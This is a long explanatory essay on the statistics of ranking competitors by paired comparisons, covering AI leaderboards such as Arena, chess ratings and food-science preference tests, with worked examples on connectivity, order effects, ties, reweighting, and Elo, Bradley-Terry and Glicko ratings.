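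The sequential test gives each model a starting score of 1. If the test is designed to detect a 75% win rate, a model's score rises by half when it wins a vote and falls by half when it loses. A model that is no better than its rival has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20, so the organiser can stop as soon as either model gets there. An organiser who instead repeated an ordinary significance test after every vote, and stopped at the first significant result, would eventually declare one of two equal models better.

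If the true win rate is 75%, the test needs about 23 votes on average. If the true gap is 10 rating points, it needs about 7,200, even with bets of exactly the right size. If the models are exactly equal, the test would usually never stop, so the organiser would need to limit the number of votes.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also choose the prompts. A language model predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference, and the test draws those more often, while people still cast the votes. The test adjusts each vote's effect on the stake for how often it draws that prompt, so the result still applies to the original mix of prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally important, and people prefer the same model 90% of the time on one and 60% of the time on the other. An ideal selection would use the first prompt for 58% of the votes and need about 9% fewer votes in total. Bad predictions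 slow the test down but don't raise its error rate above the limit.

Both methods produced accurate rankings using about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. Arena could adopt only half of the approach, because its visitors write the prompts. The method produces an order without ratings, and it assumes that a consistent order exists. If some models form cycles, the order can depend on which pairs the algorithm compares.

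### Why the network has to be connected

Bradley could rate variations 3 and 4 of his taste test without comparing them directly because both had been compared with variations 1 and 2. He calls a design connected if every group of items has at least one direct comparison with an item outside it. If a design isn't connected, the results give no information about how the separate groups compare.

A unique set of finite ratings also requires that, however one divides the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. This follows from a 1957 theorem by the mathematician Lester Ford, which Han, Luo and Xu (2026) cite in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. In an example from Bradley, if variations 2 and 3 had won every comparison with variations 1 and 4, the data would still show that variation 2 beat variation 3 in 46 of 63 comparisons, and that variation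 1 beat variation 4 in 23 of 57. But the gap between the stronger pair and the weaker pair would have no upper limit.

The connected design that uses the fewest pairs is a tree, which links N items with N − 1 pairs. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses randomly drawn trees to limit calls to an AI judge. With one verdict per pair, a tree can never meet Ford's condition, so the method adds a penalty that keeps the ratings finite. The size of the gaps between ratings then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

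Most large comparison networks are connected, but some groups can be linked by only a few comparisons. Suppose the chess players of two countries play thousands of domestic games and only 25 against each other. If those 25 games are between evenly matched players, the standard error of the estimated rating gap between the two national pools is 347/√25, or about 69 points, and the 95% interval is ±136. Another ten thousand domestic games would improve the ranking within each country but leave this interval unchanged. A player rated 2,000 in one country could be much stronger than a player rated 2,000 in the other, and we could find out only by having more international games played.

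Han and colleagues describe the same effect by treating each compared pair as an electrical wire that conducts better the more often the pair is compared. The main part of the error in the estimated gap between two items grows with the square root of the resistance between them, counting every route through the network. Resistance is high when the only route is a long chain or includes a pair with few comparisons, and adding parallel routes lowers it. In the chess example, all current between the countries has to pass through the same 25 games.

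In a well-connected network, the resistance between two items depends almost entirely on how many comparisons each has had. If they have had a and b comparisons with opponents of similar strength, then

standard error of the gap ≈ 347 × √(1/a + 1/b)

If two models have each been in about 40,000 battles, the Text Arena average, the difference between their ratings has a standard error of about 2.5 points. That gives an interval of about ±5 points, which is as large as the gap between the top two models. For a new model with 1,000 battles, the standard error of the difference from any established model is about 11 points, whether or not the two have been compared directly. Ties and repeated votes would widen all these intervals.

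### When indirect comparisons mislead

All this assumes that indirect evidence agrees with direct evidence. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues checked this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. For each pair, they compared the odds in direct battles with the odds implied by results against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the two agreed almost perfectly, with direct log-odds on average 0.99 times the indirect ones.

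Direct battles between related models were more one-sided than their results against other models implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, while their results against opponents they had in common implied 60.3%. In rating points, the direct gap is 105 and the indirect gap is 73. For versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with an interval of 1.20 to 1.76. They were 1.26 times as large for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 times as large for other models from the same company. A set of votes from 2025 showed the same tendency but was too small to be conclusive for any one type of pair.

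Thurstone's model offers an explanation. A judge's impressions of two near-copies tend to rise and fall together, since a prompt that suits one usually suits the other. The shared variation cancels in the comparison, so the few remaining differences decide it. If the impressions have correlation r, the win rate becomes

P(A beats B) = Φ(d / (s√(2(1 − r))))

which is the formula for independent impressions with a smaller denominator. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, if the impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated.

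Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard. It matters more when a company is deciding whether its new version is better than the old one, and the company should then compare the two directly. A schedule that often pairs related models would also produce somewhat different ratings from one that rarely does.

### Order effects and how to balance them

The order or position of the competitors can affect a result even when the pairing is fair. In chess, White moves first and scores about 54% or 55% in strong play, which is worth roughly 30 to 35 rating points. In team sports, the home side has an advantage. A taster may favour whichever sample comes first. Tasters may also judge a mild sauce differently after a hot one, which food scientists call a carry-over effect.

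Organisers can design comparisons to cancel such effects. Football leagues have each pair of clubs meet once at each ground, and chess organisers try to give every player White about half the time. Half of a tasting panel can try sample A first and the other half sample B. Imbalance matters most when a competitor has few results. If White is worth 35 points, a player who has White in seven games out of ten gets an unearned advantage averaging 14 points a game.

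With more than two samples, food scientists also want to balance what comes immediately before each one. MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues (1989), in *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation*, adapted designs that E. J. Williams had published in 1949. For four samples, a Williams design has four serving orders:

ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB

Each sample appears once in each position and comes immediately after every other sample once. For example, B follows A in the first order, and A follows B in the third. A panel of 48 would have 12 people on each order. An odd number of samples needs twice as many serving orders as samples. MacFie and colleagues printed tables for 4 to 16 samples and about 50 consumers, so that laboratories could use the designs without working them out.

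A Williams design balances tasting order across the panel as a whole, but each person tastes in only one order, so studying carry-over in an individual assessor requires a sequence balanced for that person. *Design sequences for sensory studies* (Nonyane and Theobald, 2007) describes sequences in which every sample follows every sample once, including itself. Four samples then require 17 tastings, which makes the assessor more tired. Both designs account only for the effect of the sample immediately before, and a very hot sauce may affect more than the next one.

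### Balancing an effect or estimating it

The alternative is to accept an uneven schedule and estimate the effect from the results. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) lists home advantage and order effects among the established extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. If A is the home side, has White or comes first, the formula gains a term h for the advantage in rating points:

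P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + h)/400))

The calculation finds the value of h and the ratings that together best fit the results. This works only if the competitors swap order often enough. If A always came first against B and neither met anyone else, no calculation could separate A's strength from the advantage of coming first.

Balancing requires neither a formula nor knowledge of the effect's size. Suppose A is 100 points stronger than B and the first position is worth 50 points. If A always comes first, the measured gap is 150 points. If each comes first half the time, the gap is 98 points, because averaging the two win rates pulls the result slightly towards 50%. Estimating the position effect can remove this small distortion and correct for an uneven schedule, but a single h assumes that every competitor gains the same amount. If the first position helped only long answers, for example,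 errors would remain. Doing both takes little extra work, and the h term can correct any imbalance left by the design.

For DSArena, Sun and colleagues randomly assigned the two analyses to positions A and B and hid which side held the model that the user had picked. They included a position term when studying which features of a report attract votes, but not when calculating the leaderboard, and they did not report the term's size. Leaving it out of the leaderboard probably makes little difference. The leading model had 366 comparisons, so random assignment would typically leave its share of A positions within about 2.6 percentage points of half. Even if position A were worth 30 rating points, an imbalance of that size would shift the model's rating by less than 2 points.

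Arena had to rely more on estimation for the battles it converts from ordinary chats. Besides the bias towards the answer on the left, Arena found that these votes favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 it added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation for text, vision, search and documents, so that these terms, rather than the ratings, absorb the advantage. Arena did not publish the size of either effect with the announcement.

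If the site puts each model on the left half the time, the left-hand advantage nearly cancels out without any correction. The advantage from earlier replies still needs correcting because users choose which model to chat with, so a company whose models are popular in ordinary chats will more often have supplied those replies and will benefit more often. This is a carry-over effect like the one after a hot sauce, but Arena can't set the serving order as a laboratory would. Its correction assumes that the benefit is the same for every company, although a model with a very distinctive style might gain more when the earlier replies are in that style.

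Scale's rival site builds this kind of carry-over into every battle. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, one answer comes from the model the user was already talking to and the other from a sampled opponent. The first model is in effect the home side, and Scale could estimate its advantage as a sports league would, provided that each model sometimes appears in each role.

### Arena's sampling policy

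According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a publicly available model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard, and usually has more. Each public model typically has the same chance of appearing, though Arena adjusts this for the integrity of the leaderboard and for users' experience. In an earlier reply to critics, Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve that experience. That practice has led to a dispute about whether the sampling favours large companies.

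With the minimum 1,000 votes, a new model's rating has a confidence interval about 43 points wide, even if no vote is a tie. Only 35 points separated first place from fifteenth on Text Arena in November 2026, so a model that enters with that few votes could belong almost anywhere among the leaders.

Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. Unreleased models are therefore never compared directly with each other, and the public models connect the whole network. A company testing two unreleased versions can compare them only through their results against public models. Bakshi and colleagues found that such indirect results tend to understate how decisively voters would choose between the two in a direct battle.

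Arena also retires models, for example when a newer one in the same series replaces them. It still includes their old battles in the calculation because they help show how strong the remaining models are. The published vote counts have included these battles since August 2025.

### What reweighting corrects and what it costs

Retired and newly added models have far fewer battles than long-standing ones. In July 2025 LMArena introduced an improved scheme that weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear. The scheme is part of Arena-Rank, the ranking code that LMArena later released publicly.

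If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, uneven sampling would make some ratings less precise but would not bias them, and reweighting would be unnecessary. But the model is only approximately right, so a rating is a kind of average over opponents, and the most frequent opponents influence it most. Suppose model A wins 60% of 9,000 battles against B and 40% of 1,000 battles against C, and B and C are equally strong. Without weights, A wins 58% overall and appears 56 points stronger than its opponents. If each opponent counts equally, A wins 50% and appears level with them.

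The weights make the result less precise, because the 1,000 battles against C now count as much as the 9,000 against B. The 10,000 battles are only as informative as 3,600 equally weighted ones, and the interval is about 1.65 times as wide. After the change, Arena reported wider intervals and therefore more models sharing a rank, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the image leaderboard.

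Arena's policy goes too far in claiming that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". Reweighting can make rare battles count more, but it cannot supply results for pairs that never met. It also assumes that the recorded battles are representative. A retired model's battles come from the voters and prompts of its own time, and giving them more weight does not show how the model would do against today's models.

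## Recording ties and "no preference" answers

Users may vote for a tie for several reasons, only one of which is good evidence that the two models are equally strong. A user who finds two wedding toasts equally charming provides that evidence. Other users may vote for a tie because the prompt was so easy that both models got it right, such as a question about the capital of Australia, or so hard that both got it wrong, such as a request for a mathematical proof. Some can't follow either answer, perhaps on a question about tax law, and others don't care which is better and want to get back to work.

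The right way to count ties depends on why voters most often declare them. If a voter compares two answers and finds them equally good, the tie should move the models' ratings closer together. A tie caused by an easy prompt or an impatient voter carries little information about either model. Separate buttons for two good answers and two bad ones would record part of this difference, but the usual rating formulas treat all ties alike.

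### Draws in chess

A chess draw is now worth half a point to each player, but earlier players often refused to count it. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) gives examples of matches from the 1830s and 1840s in which the players replayed a drawn game.

Replaying draws has the same effect as ignoring them, and Edwards objects that this can exaggerate a difference in strength. A record of 15 wins to 4 corresponds to a gap of 230 rating points. If the same two players had also drawn 81 games, the score would be 55½ to 44½, which corresponds to 38 points. Most observers would call players with the second record close, since neither could usually beat the other.

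Strong chess players draw more often than weak ones. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 games from international events between 1995 and 2007, between players rated within 200 points of each other. About 39% were draws, and the share rose with the players' average rating, even after adjusting for the rating gap between them. In 24,888 games from US Opens, a formula in which the draw rate depends on the players' strength also fitted better than one with a constant rate. Glickman attributes the pattern to stronger players making fewer mistakes and being better at neutralising each other's strategies. AI models could also tie more often as they improve, because more prompts become easy for both models, unless users respond by asking harder questions.

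### Forcing a choice or allowing "no preference"

A tasting laboratory can rule out ties by making every respondent choose. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012), an older edition of an American standard, permits either this or a "no preference" option. In a forced choice, respondents without a preference pick a sample at random and can say so in a comment. If the form includes "no preference", the laboratory typically divides those answers between the two products. ASTM advises it to report their percentage whether or not it divides them. Castura's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (2018) reports that ASTM's guide for advertising claims has also redistributed these answers to produce a two-way result.

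How analysts divide the "no preference" answers affects the conclusion. Suppose 1,000 consumers compare two sauces, and 400 prefer A, 300 prefer B and 300 have no preference. Splitting the last 300 evenly gives 550 to 450. Splitting them in proportion to the stated preferences gives 571 to 429, and an analyst who then treats all 1,000 answers as real choices will calculate a confidence interval 16% too narrow.

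Forcing a choice keeps the analysis simple and may bring out weak preferences people would otherwise not report, but it also adds noise. If the 300 undecided consumers choose at random, the laboratory needs about 43% more respondents to measure A's lead as precisely as it would by splitting their answers evenly. Under the Thurstonian model, undecided people lean slightly towards whichever sauce made the better impression, and the laboratory still needs about 23% more respondents. Undecided people may also follow a habit, such as naming the first sample. Balancing the serving order stops that habit from favouring one product but doesn't remove the noise.

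### Preferences between identical samples

Offering "no preference" works only if people without a preference choose it, and many don't. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. When the samples were potato chips and the answer sheet had one "no preference" option, about 30% chose it, wherever it appeared on the sheet. The other 70% reported a preference that could not reflect any difference between the products. When the researchers offered two or three versions of "no preference", up to about 60% chose one of them.

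An ordinary preference test can apply this idea by including a placebo pair, two identical samples, among the pairs that differ. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, used placebo pairs of potato chips, orange juices and chocolate chip cookies. They compared three ways of answering: a direct choice with a "no preference" option, a nine-point scale of liking, and a six-point scale that combined liking with willingness to buy. Most consumers reported a preference between the identical samples. These false preferences were somewhat less common with the two scales than with the direct choice, and least common with the six-point scale. Kim and colleagues attribute the six-point scale's result to its smaller number of categories, which makes two samples more likely to get the same mark.

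Food scientists usually attribute false preferences to demand characteristics, the cues in a test that suggest what answer the experimenter wants. A person who is given two cups and asked which they prefer will assume that the contents differ. In Thurstone's model, two sips from the same bottle can make different impressions, so a false preference may also be an honest report of that difference.

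The effect of the wording suggests that demand characteristics cause much of the problem. In many tests, only about 20% to 35% of consumers report no preference for the placebo pair. The unusual instructions and questions in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* raised this share to 80% to 90%. Variation between sips can hardly explain such a change, although the instructions may also have made people ignore small differences they noticed.

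The rate also depends on who is tasting. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave 96 Americans and 192 Japanese six pairs of grapefruit juice, three of which contained identical samples. The Americans answered "no preference" for 24% of the identical pairs and the Japanese for 9%. The researchers found no clear tendency to choose the first sample or the one with the higher code number. False preferences can therefore be common even when position has little effect, and swapping the order of two answers won't reveal them.

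### Comparing a real pair with its placebo

The answers to a placebo pair show how people respond when there is nothing to prefer. Ennis and Ennis proposed in 2012 that each product category should have an "identicality norm", the share of people expected to report a preference between identical samples.

Suppose 200 consumers compare two real products, and 90 prefer A, 90 prefer B and 20 have no preference. An ordinary analysis finds no difference, because equal numbers prefer A and B. But suppose that when these consumers compare identical products, 30% normally have no preference and the rest divide evenly. If A and B were identical, about 70 would prefer A, 70 would prefer B and 60 would have no preference. A chi-squared test squares each difference between an observed and an expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. The total here is 38, far above the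 5.99 threshold for the usual 5% level. The consumers can evidently tell the products apart, but they form two groups with opposite tastes.

This conclusion would be wrong if the norm came from the wrong population. At the 9% rate that Hasegawa and colleagues found among Japanese tasters, identical products would get about 91 votes each and 18 "no preference" answers, almost exactly the observed result.

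The norm is also uncertain. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, found that the test proposed by Ennis and Ennis gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. If it comes from a separate placebo group no larger than the test group, the false-alarm rate rises from the intended 5% to about 22%, because the calculation ignores half of the chance variation. A test that allows for chance variation in both samples avoids this. In the example, with 200 people in the placebo group as well, such a test gives a total of 25 instead of 38, which still clearly indicates a difference. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests in simulations and identified two that kept false alarms under control at typical sample sizes and detected real differences well.

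A laboratory can also use the placebo pair to screen individuals. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes removing consumers who report a preference between identical samples. This is fairer than removing people who disagree with the majority, because the placebo question has a correct answer. However, it greatly reduces the sample. In the grapefruit juice study, screening on a single identical pair would keep about a quarter of the Americans and a tenth of the Japanese. In tests with chips, milk and orange juice, Sung and colleagues lost fewer people when they asked about buying instead of liking. The people who pass may still differ from ordinary shoppers, so using the placebo answers as a baseline seems safer for a consumer panel.

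### Five ways to count 300 ties

An AI leaderboard could collect the same 1,000 answers, with 400 wins for A, 300 for B and 300 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a score of 55%, or a rating lead of 35 points. Dropping the ties raises its score to 57.1% (400 of 700) and its lead to 50 points.

Three other methods include the tie as a separate outcome. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that the judge reports a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold. If d is A's rating minus B's and t is the threshold in rating points, then

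P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d − t)/400))

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d + t)/400))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The observed shares of 40% and 30% require d − t to be −70.4 and −d − t to be −147.2. Solving the two equations gives a gap of 38 points and a threshold of 109.

The Thurstonian version is called the two-alternative-choice model, although it allows three answers. It uses the same threshold but replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with the normal curve:

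P(A beats B) = Φ((d − t) / (s√2))

With s set at 200 points, the gap is again 38 points and the threshold is 110. TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft researchers designed to match players on Xbox Live, uses this kind of threshold, called a draw margin. *A Thurstonian model and statistical inference* applies the two-alternative-choice model to test pairs and placebo pairs together. The true gap for a placebo pair is zero, so its tie rate depends only on the threshold. A "no preference" rate of 30% for these pairs implies a threshold of 109 points, and a rate of 9% implies 32.

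Davidson's model, from 1970, adds a term for ties to the Bradley-Terry formula. If the models' strengths are a and b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b + v√(ab))

P(tie) = v√(ab) / (a + b + v√(ab))

where v sets how common ties are. The formula for B's chance of winning has b on top instead of a, so the odds of a win for A against a win for B are a to b, whatever the value of v. The estimated gap for this pair is therefore 50 points, exactly as if the analyst had dropped the ties, and v is 300/√(400 × 300), or 0.87.

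| Method | Rating gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ties as half-wins | 35 points | ±18 |
| Ties dropped | 50 points | ±26 |
| Davidson | 50 points | ±26 |
| Rao-Kupper | 38 points | ±20 |
| Thurstonian, with threshold | 38 points | ±20 |

All five methods give almost the same evidence that A is better, since each gap is about 3.8 times its standard error, but the gaps measure different things. The 35-point gap reflects A's average score over all battles, and the 50-point gap reflects its chance of winning when a voter picks a winner.

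The choice of method matters more when pairs have different tie rates. In an example from Edwards, one match ends with 48 wins, 24 losses and no draws, and another with 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws. Counting draws as half-wins makes both scores 48 to 24 and both rating gaps 120 points. Fitting Davidson's model to each match separately gives gaps of 120 and 241 points, and the Rao-Kupper model gives 120 and 161.

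Edwards, like the statistician H. A. David before him, considers this a weakness of Davidson's model, because many draws suggest that the players are close. He proposes estimating the strengths first and the draw rate afterwards. Glickman regards the property as an advantage, since adding ties to the model doesn't distort the comparison of wins with losses. The disagreement is less serious on a large leaderboard, because Davidson's model uses one value of v for every pair. If all pairs have met equally often, the model then ranks the entrants by their scores, counting each draw as half a win.

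Even the half-point rule implies a particular draw rate. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that Elo's treatment of draws is equivalent, apart from the scale, to Davidson's model with v fixed at 2, which implies that two equal competitors would draw half of their games. It proposes adjusting v to the data, which adds almost no work to each rating update.

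### What ties on Arena mean

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to 1,374,996 Arena votes, 20.4% of them ties, on 129 AI models. With a single tie parameter, neither model predicted the ties well. Their typical errors were 104 and 110 ties per pair of AI models, respectively, with more weight given to pairs that were compared more often.

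Ameli and colleagues then let the tie parameter vary between pairs. A separate parameter for each pair would have required 3,455 parameters, so they calculated each pair's value by adding contributions from its two models. In versions with 20 tie parameters per model, the typical error fell to about 17 votes. On this measure the improvement is about sixfold, much less than the "two orders of magnitude" they claim. The error is also measured on the same votes used to fit the parameters, and those versions have 2,709 parameters instead of 130.

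Some variation between pairs is expected. If a voter's impressions of two near-copies have a correlation of 0.47, as the results of Bakshi and colleagues suggest, and the threshold is 110 points as in the example, two equally strong near-copies would tie in 41% of battles instead of 30%. Near-copies should therefore tie more often than unrelated models, even though their decisive votes are more one-sided. The choice of tie model had little effect on the leading models, whose ranks stayed stable in all the versions that Ameli and colleagues compared. The ranks of weaker models varied more.

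In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether Arena ties are evidence that two models are equally strong. They used 106,000 text battles, 24,000 search battles and 30,000 battles involving images, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were ties. They went through each dataset in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this twice for each of four rating systems, once updating the ratings after every battle and once leaving them unchanged after a tie.

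Ignoring ties made the predictions slightly better, even though the systems still had to predict ties in the test. For search battles, the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry system rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill to 3.0% for Elo. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen results produced no gain, so the improvement did not come from using fewer results. All four systems updated ratings one battle at a time, so the gain might be different for Arena's method, which fits all votes together.

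To find out where ties come from, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more common than usual for the easiest prompts and 35% more common for the most objective ones. The most subjective prompts had fewer ties than usual, and prompts with other ratings had about the usual share. Easy prompts can therefore explain only some of the ties.

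Tang and colleagues also found that AI models with similar ratings tied only slightly more often than models further apart. Ties were rarer, by 4% to 11%, only in the tenth of battles with the largest rating gaps. They take this as further evidence that ties do not indicate equality, but the ordinary tie models also predict a small decline. With the Davidson parameters from the example, equal models tie in 30.2% of battles and models 200 points apart tie in 27.0%. The Rao-Kupper model predicts a larger fall, to 22.7%. A single tie is weak evidence of equality under either tie model, so this result doesn't show that the tie models are wrong.

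A better reason for caution about half-wins is that easy prompts are linked to more ties. Suppose Arena's users began asking easier questions, so that ties rose from 30% to 50% while A still won four decisive votes for every three that B won. The gap with ties as half-wins would fall from 35 points to 25, while the gap with ties dropped would stay at 50. The half-win gap correctly describes how much the choice of model matters for the average prompt, but the gap without ties is better for tracking the models themselves, provided that easy prompts caused the extra ties. If a leaderboard published the tie rate beside the ratings, as ASTM recommends for "no preference" answers, readers could distinguish a change in the prompts from a change in the models.

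### Skipped votes and battles between identical models

When Arena creates a battle from a one-model chat, a user who doesn't want to choose can skip the vote. Arena discards skipped votes, so all the votes it keeps from these battles are decisive.

This makes sense if people skip mainly because they want to continue their conversation. If they skip because the answers seem equally good, Arena loses evidence that the models are close. According to Ameli and colleagues, Arena's 2024 method counted a tie as half a win for each model. Suppose it still does, and two models have 1,000 ordinary battles, with 400 wins, 300 losses and 300 ties, and 1,000 converted battles, with the same wins and losses but 300 skips. The ordinary battles alone give a gap of 35 points, the converted battles alone give 50, and all the battles together give 41. A model with many converted battles could then have slightly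 exaggerated gaps compared with one that has few. Arena could check for this by comparing how often users skip with how often they vote for a tie on similar prompts.

A battle between a model and itself would be the closest equivalent to a placebo pair. Arena has occasionally produced such battles by accident, when it briefly served one model through two connections at once. Since October 2025 it has removed them from the leaderboard data. Removing them is right for calculating ratings, since the true gap is zero however people vote, but these votes could provide a baseline for how often voters declare a tie between identical models.

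The baseline would help interpret pairs of models with equal wins. If two models tie as often as a model does with itself, voters may have no consistent reason to prefer either. If they tie much less often, the models probably appeal to different voters or suit different prompts, like the two products with 90 supporters each. About 900 self-battles would be enough to measure a tie rate near 30% to within three percentage points. Arena would need separate baselines for different kinds of prompt, since easy prompts produce more ties.

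A preference in a self-battle may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model usually writes a different answer each time. Two identical texts would be a stricter test, but unlike tasters with two cups of the same juice, voters would see immediately that the texts were identical.

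## Calculating the ratings and their uncertainty

After collecting the results and deciding how to count ties, an organiser can calculate ratings in two common ways. The Elo system adjusts the ratings after each result, while the usual Bradley-Terry calculation fits all the results together. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) points out that the two methods predict results with mathematically equivalent formulas. Historically, statisticians used the Bradley-Terry model mainly to rank items, while the Elo system was also meant to make updates easy as new results came in.

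### The same results in a different order

Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 points, K is 32, and each wins two of their four battles.

| Battles played | A's rating if it wins the first two | A's rating if it wins the last two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,016 | 984 |
| 2 | 1,031 | 969 |
| 3 | 1,012 | 988 |
| 4 | 995 | 1,005 |

Suppose models A and B start with equal Elo ratings and each wins two of four comparisons, with K, the maximum rating change per comparison, set to 32. A finishes 11 points behind B if its two wins come first and 11 points ahead if its two losses come first. After two wins, A's expected score is 0.59, so it loses 19 points to B with its first loss, more than it gained from either win. The Bradley-Terry calculation uses only the totals, so it rates the two models equal in both cases.

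In chess, the order of games has a smaller effect because FIDE calculates all of a month's changes from the ratings on that month's list, so order matters only between games in different months. If these four games took place in one month, both players would stay at 1,000.

### The step size K

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes each Elo update as one step in a search for the ratings that make the observed results most probable. The Bradley-Terry calculation finds those ratings directly. K sets the size of the step, so with a larger K, ratings adjust faster to changes in strength but are noisier.

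The update rule determines the size of this trade-off. Between evenly matched players, each rating point changes the expected score by 0.00144. A rating that is one point too high therefore loses 0.00144 × K points per game on average, and the influence of every earlier result shrinks by the same fraction with each game. The table assumes a player of constant strength who meets equally strong, accurately rated opponents and never draws.

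| K | Games until a result's influence halves | Typical chance error in the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 30 points |
| 20 | 24 | 42 points |
| 32 | 15 | 53 points |
| 40 | 12 | 60 points |

FIDE uses a K of 40 for new players until they have completed 30 games, and for juniors rated below 2,300. Other players have a K of 20 until they reach 2,400, and 10 from then on. FIDE also lowers K if K times a player's number of games in one rating period would exceed 700. On average, a month's games at that limit correct a small rating error almost exactly, since 700 × 0.00144 is about 1. Above the limit, they would overshoot.

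Sequential updating suits players whose strength changes. Suppose a junior plays 300 games at a strength of 1,600, improves to 1,800 and plays another 100, all against opponents rated 1,700. Fitting the 400 games together gives a rating of about 1,650, which is 150 points below the junior's current strength. Updating the Elo rating after each game, with K = 20, will typically have brought it to about 1,790.

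For an AI model that never changes, there is no reason to give old results less weight. With K = 20, its Elo rating would still have a typical error of 42 points after a million battles, which is more than the 35 points between first and fifteenth place on Text Arena. Fitting 40,000 battles together reduces the error to about 2 points. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) makes the more general point that if competitors have fixed true strengths, jointly fitted scores converge to them but sequential scores do not.

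### Arena's change of method

Arena used the Elo system when it opened in May 2023. On 7 December 2023, LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, announced a switch from Elo to the Bradley-Terry model in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). By then the site had more than 130,000 votes.

The Elo ratings varied considerably, and LMSYS tried to find a K that kept them stable but still let new models rise quickly. It then settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and averaging the resulting ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) studied this method in simulations with 1,000 matches between two models and up to 10,000 orders. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for humour written by language models, averages Elo ratings over ten orders as a secondary check on its Bradley-Terry ratings. In the four-battle example, averaging over all six possible orders returns both models to 1,000. But shuffling hides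 which results are recent, and the main reason to update ratings one game at a time was to follow recent form.

LMSYS gave two reasons for the change. Arena has the complete record of battles in one place, so it doesn't need a method that lets people calculate ratings separately around the world, and most of its models don't change over time. The ranking stayed almost the same, but the confidence intervals improved. The intervals from shuffled Elo ratings had been too wide because they included the variation caused by the order of the votes.

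A company can change a model it hosts without telling anyone, so the organiser has to decide what counts as one model. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. The voters or the available opponents might have changed between the two periods, so LMSYS put the March version back on the site, where it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes. A pooled rating would not have described either version accurately, and the joint calculation would not have revealed the difference unless someone had split the data.

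### Ratings that state their own uncertainty

*The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) identifies the fundamental weakness of the Elo system as treating all ratings as equally precise. *Elo vs Glicko* (Kaloumenos, 2012) notes that a player's Elo rating also stays the same during a long absence. Someone who returns after five years has the same rating, with no sign that it has become less reliable.

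Glickman devised the Glicko system in the mid-1990s to correct this. It gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, or RD, which measures the rating's uncertainty. The player's true strength should lie within two RDs of the rating about 95% of the time. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, sets out the formulas. For n games against evenly matched opponents whose own ratings are precise, the rule for reducing the RD simplifies to

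new RD = 1 / √(1/RD² + n/347²)

The 347 also appeared in the standard error of a rating gap, and has the same origin. The formula adds the information from the new games to what the organiser already knew. A newcomer with an RD of 350 has an RD of about 105 after ten such games and about 35 after a hundred. When t months pass without a game, the RD grows:

new RD = √(RD² + c²t)

Here c sets how fast knowledge of a player goes out of date, and the RD cannot rise above 350. If c is 20, a two-year break raises a player's RD from 50 to 110, which widens the 95% interval from ±100 points to ±220.

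The RD also replaces K in Glicko. A rating moves by about 0.00576 × RD² times the difference between the actual and expected score, using the RD calculated after the new games. This is equivalent to a K of 63 when the RD is 105 and a K of 7 when it is 35. A result counts for less if the opponent's rating is uncertain. Beating a newcomer with an RD of 350 moves a rating about two thirds as much as beating an equally rated player whose rating is well established.

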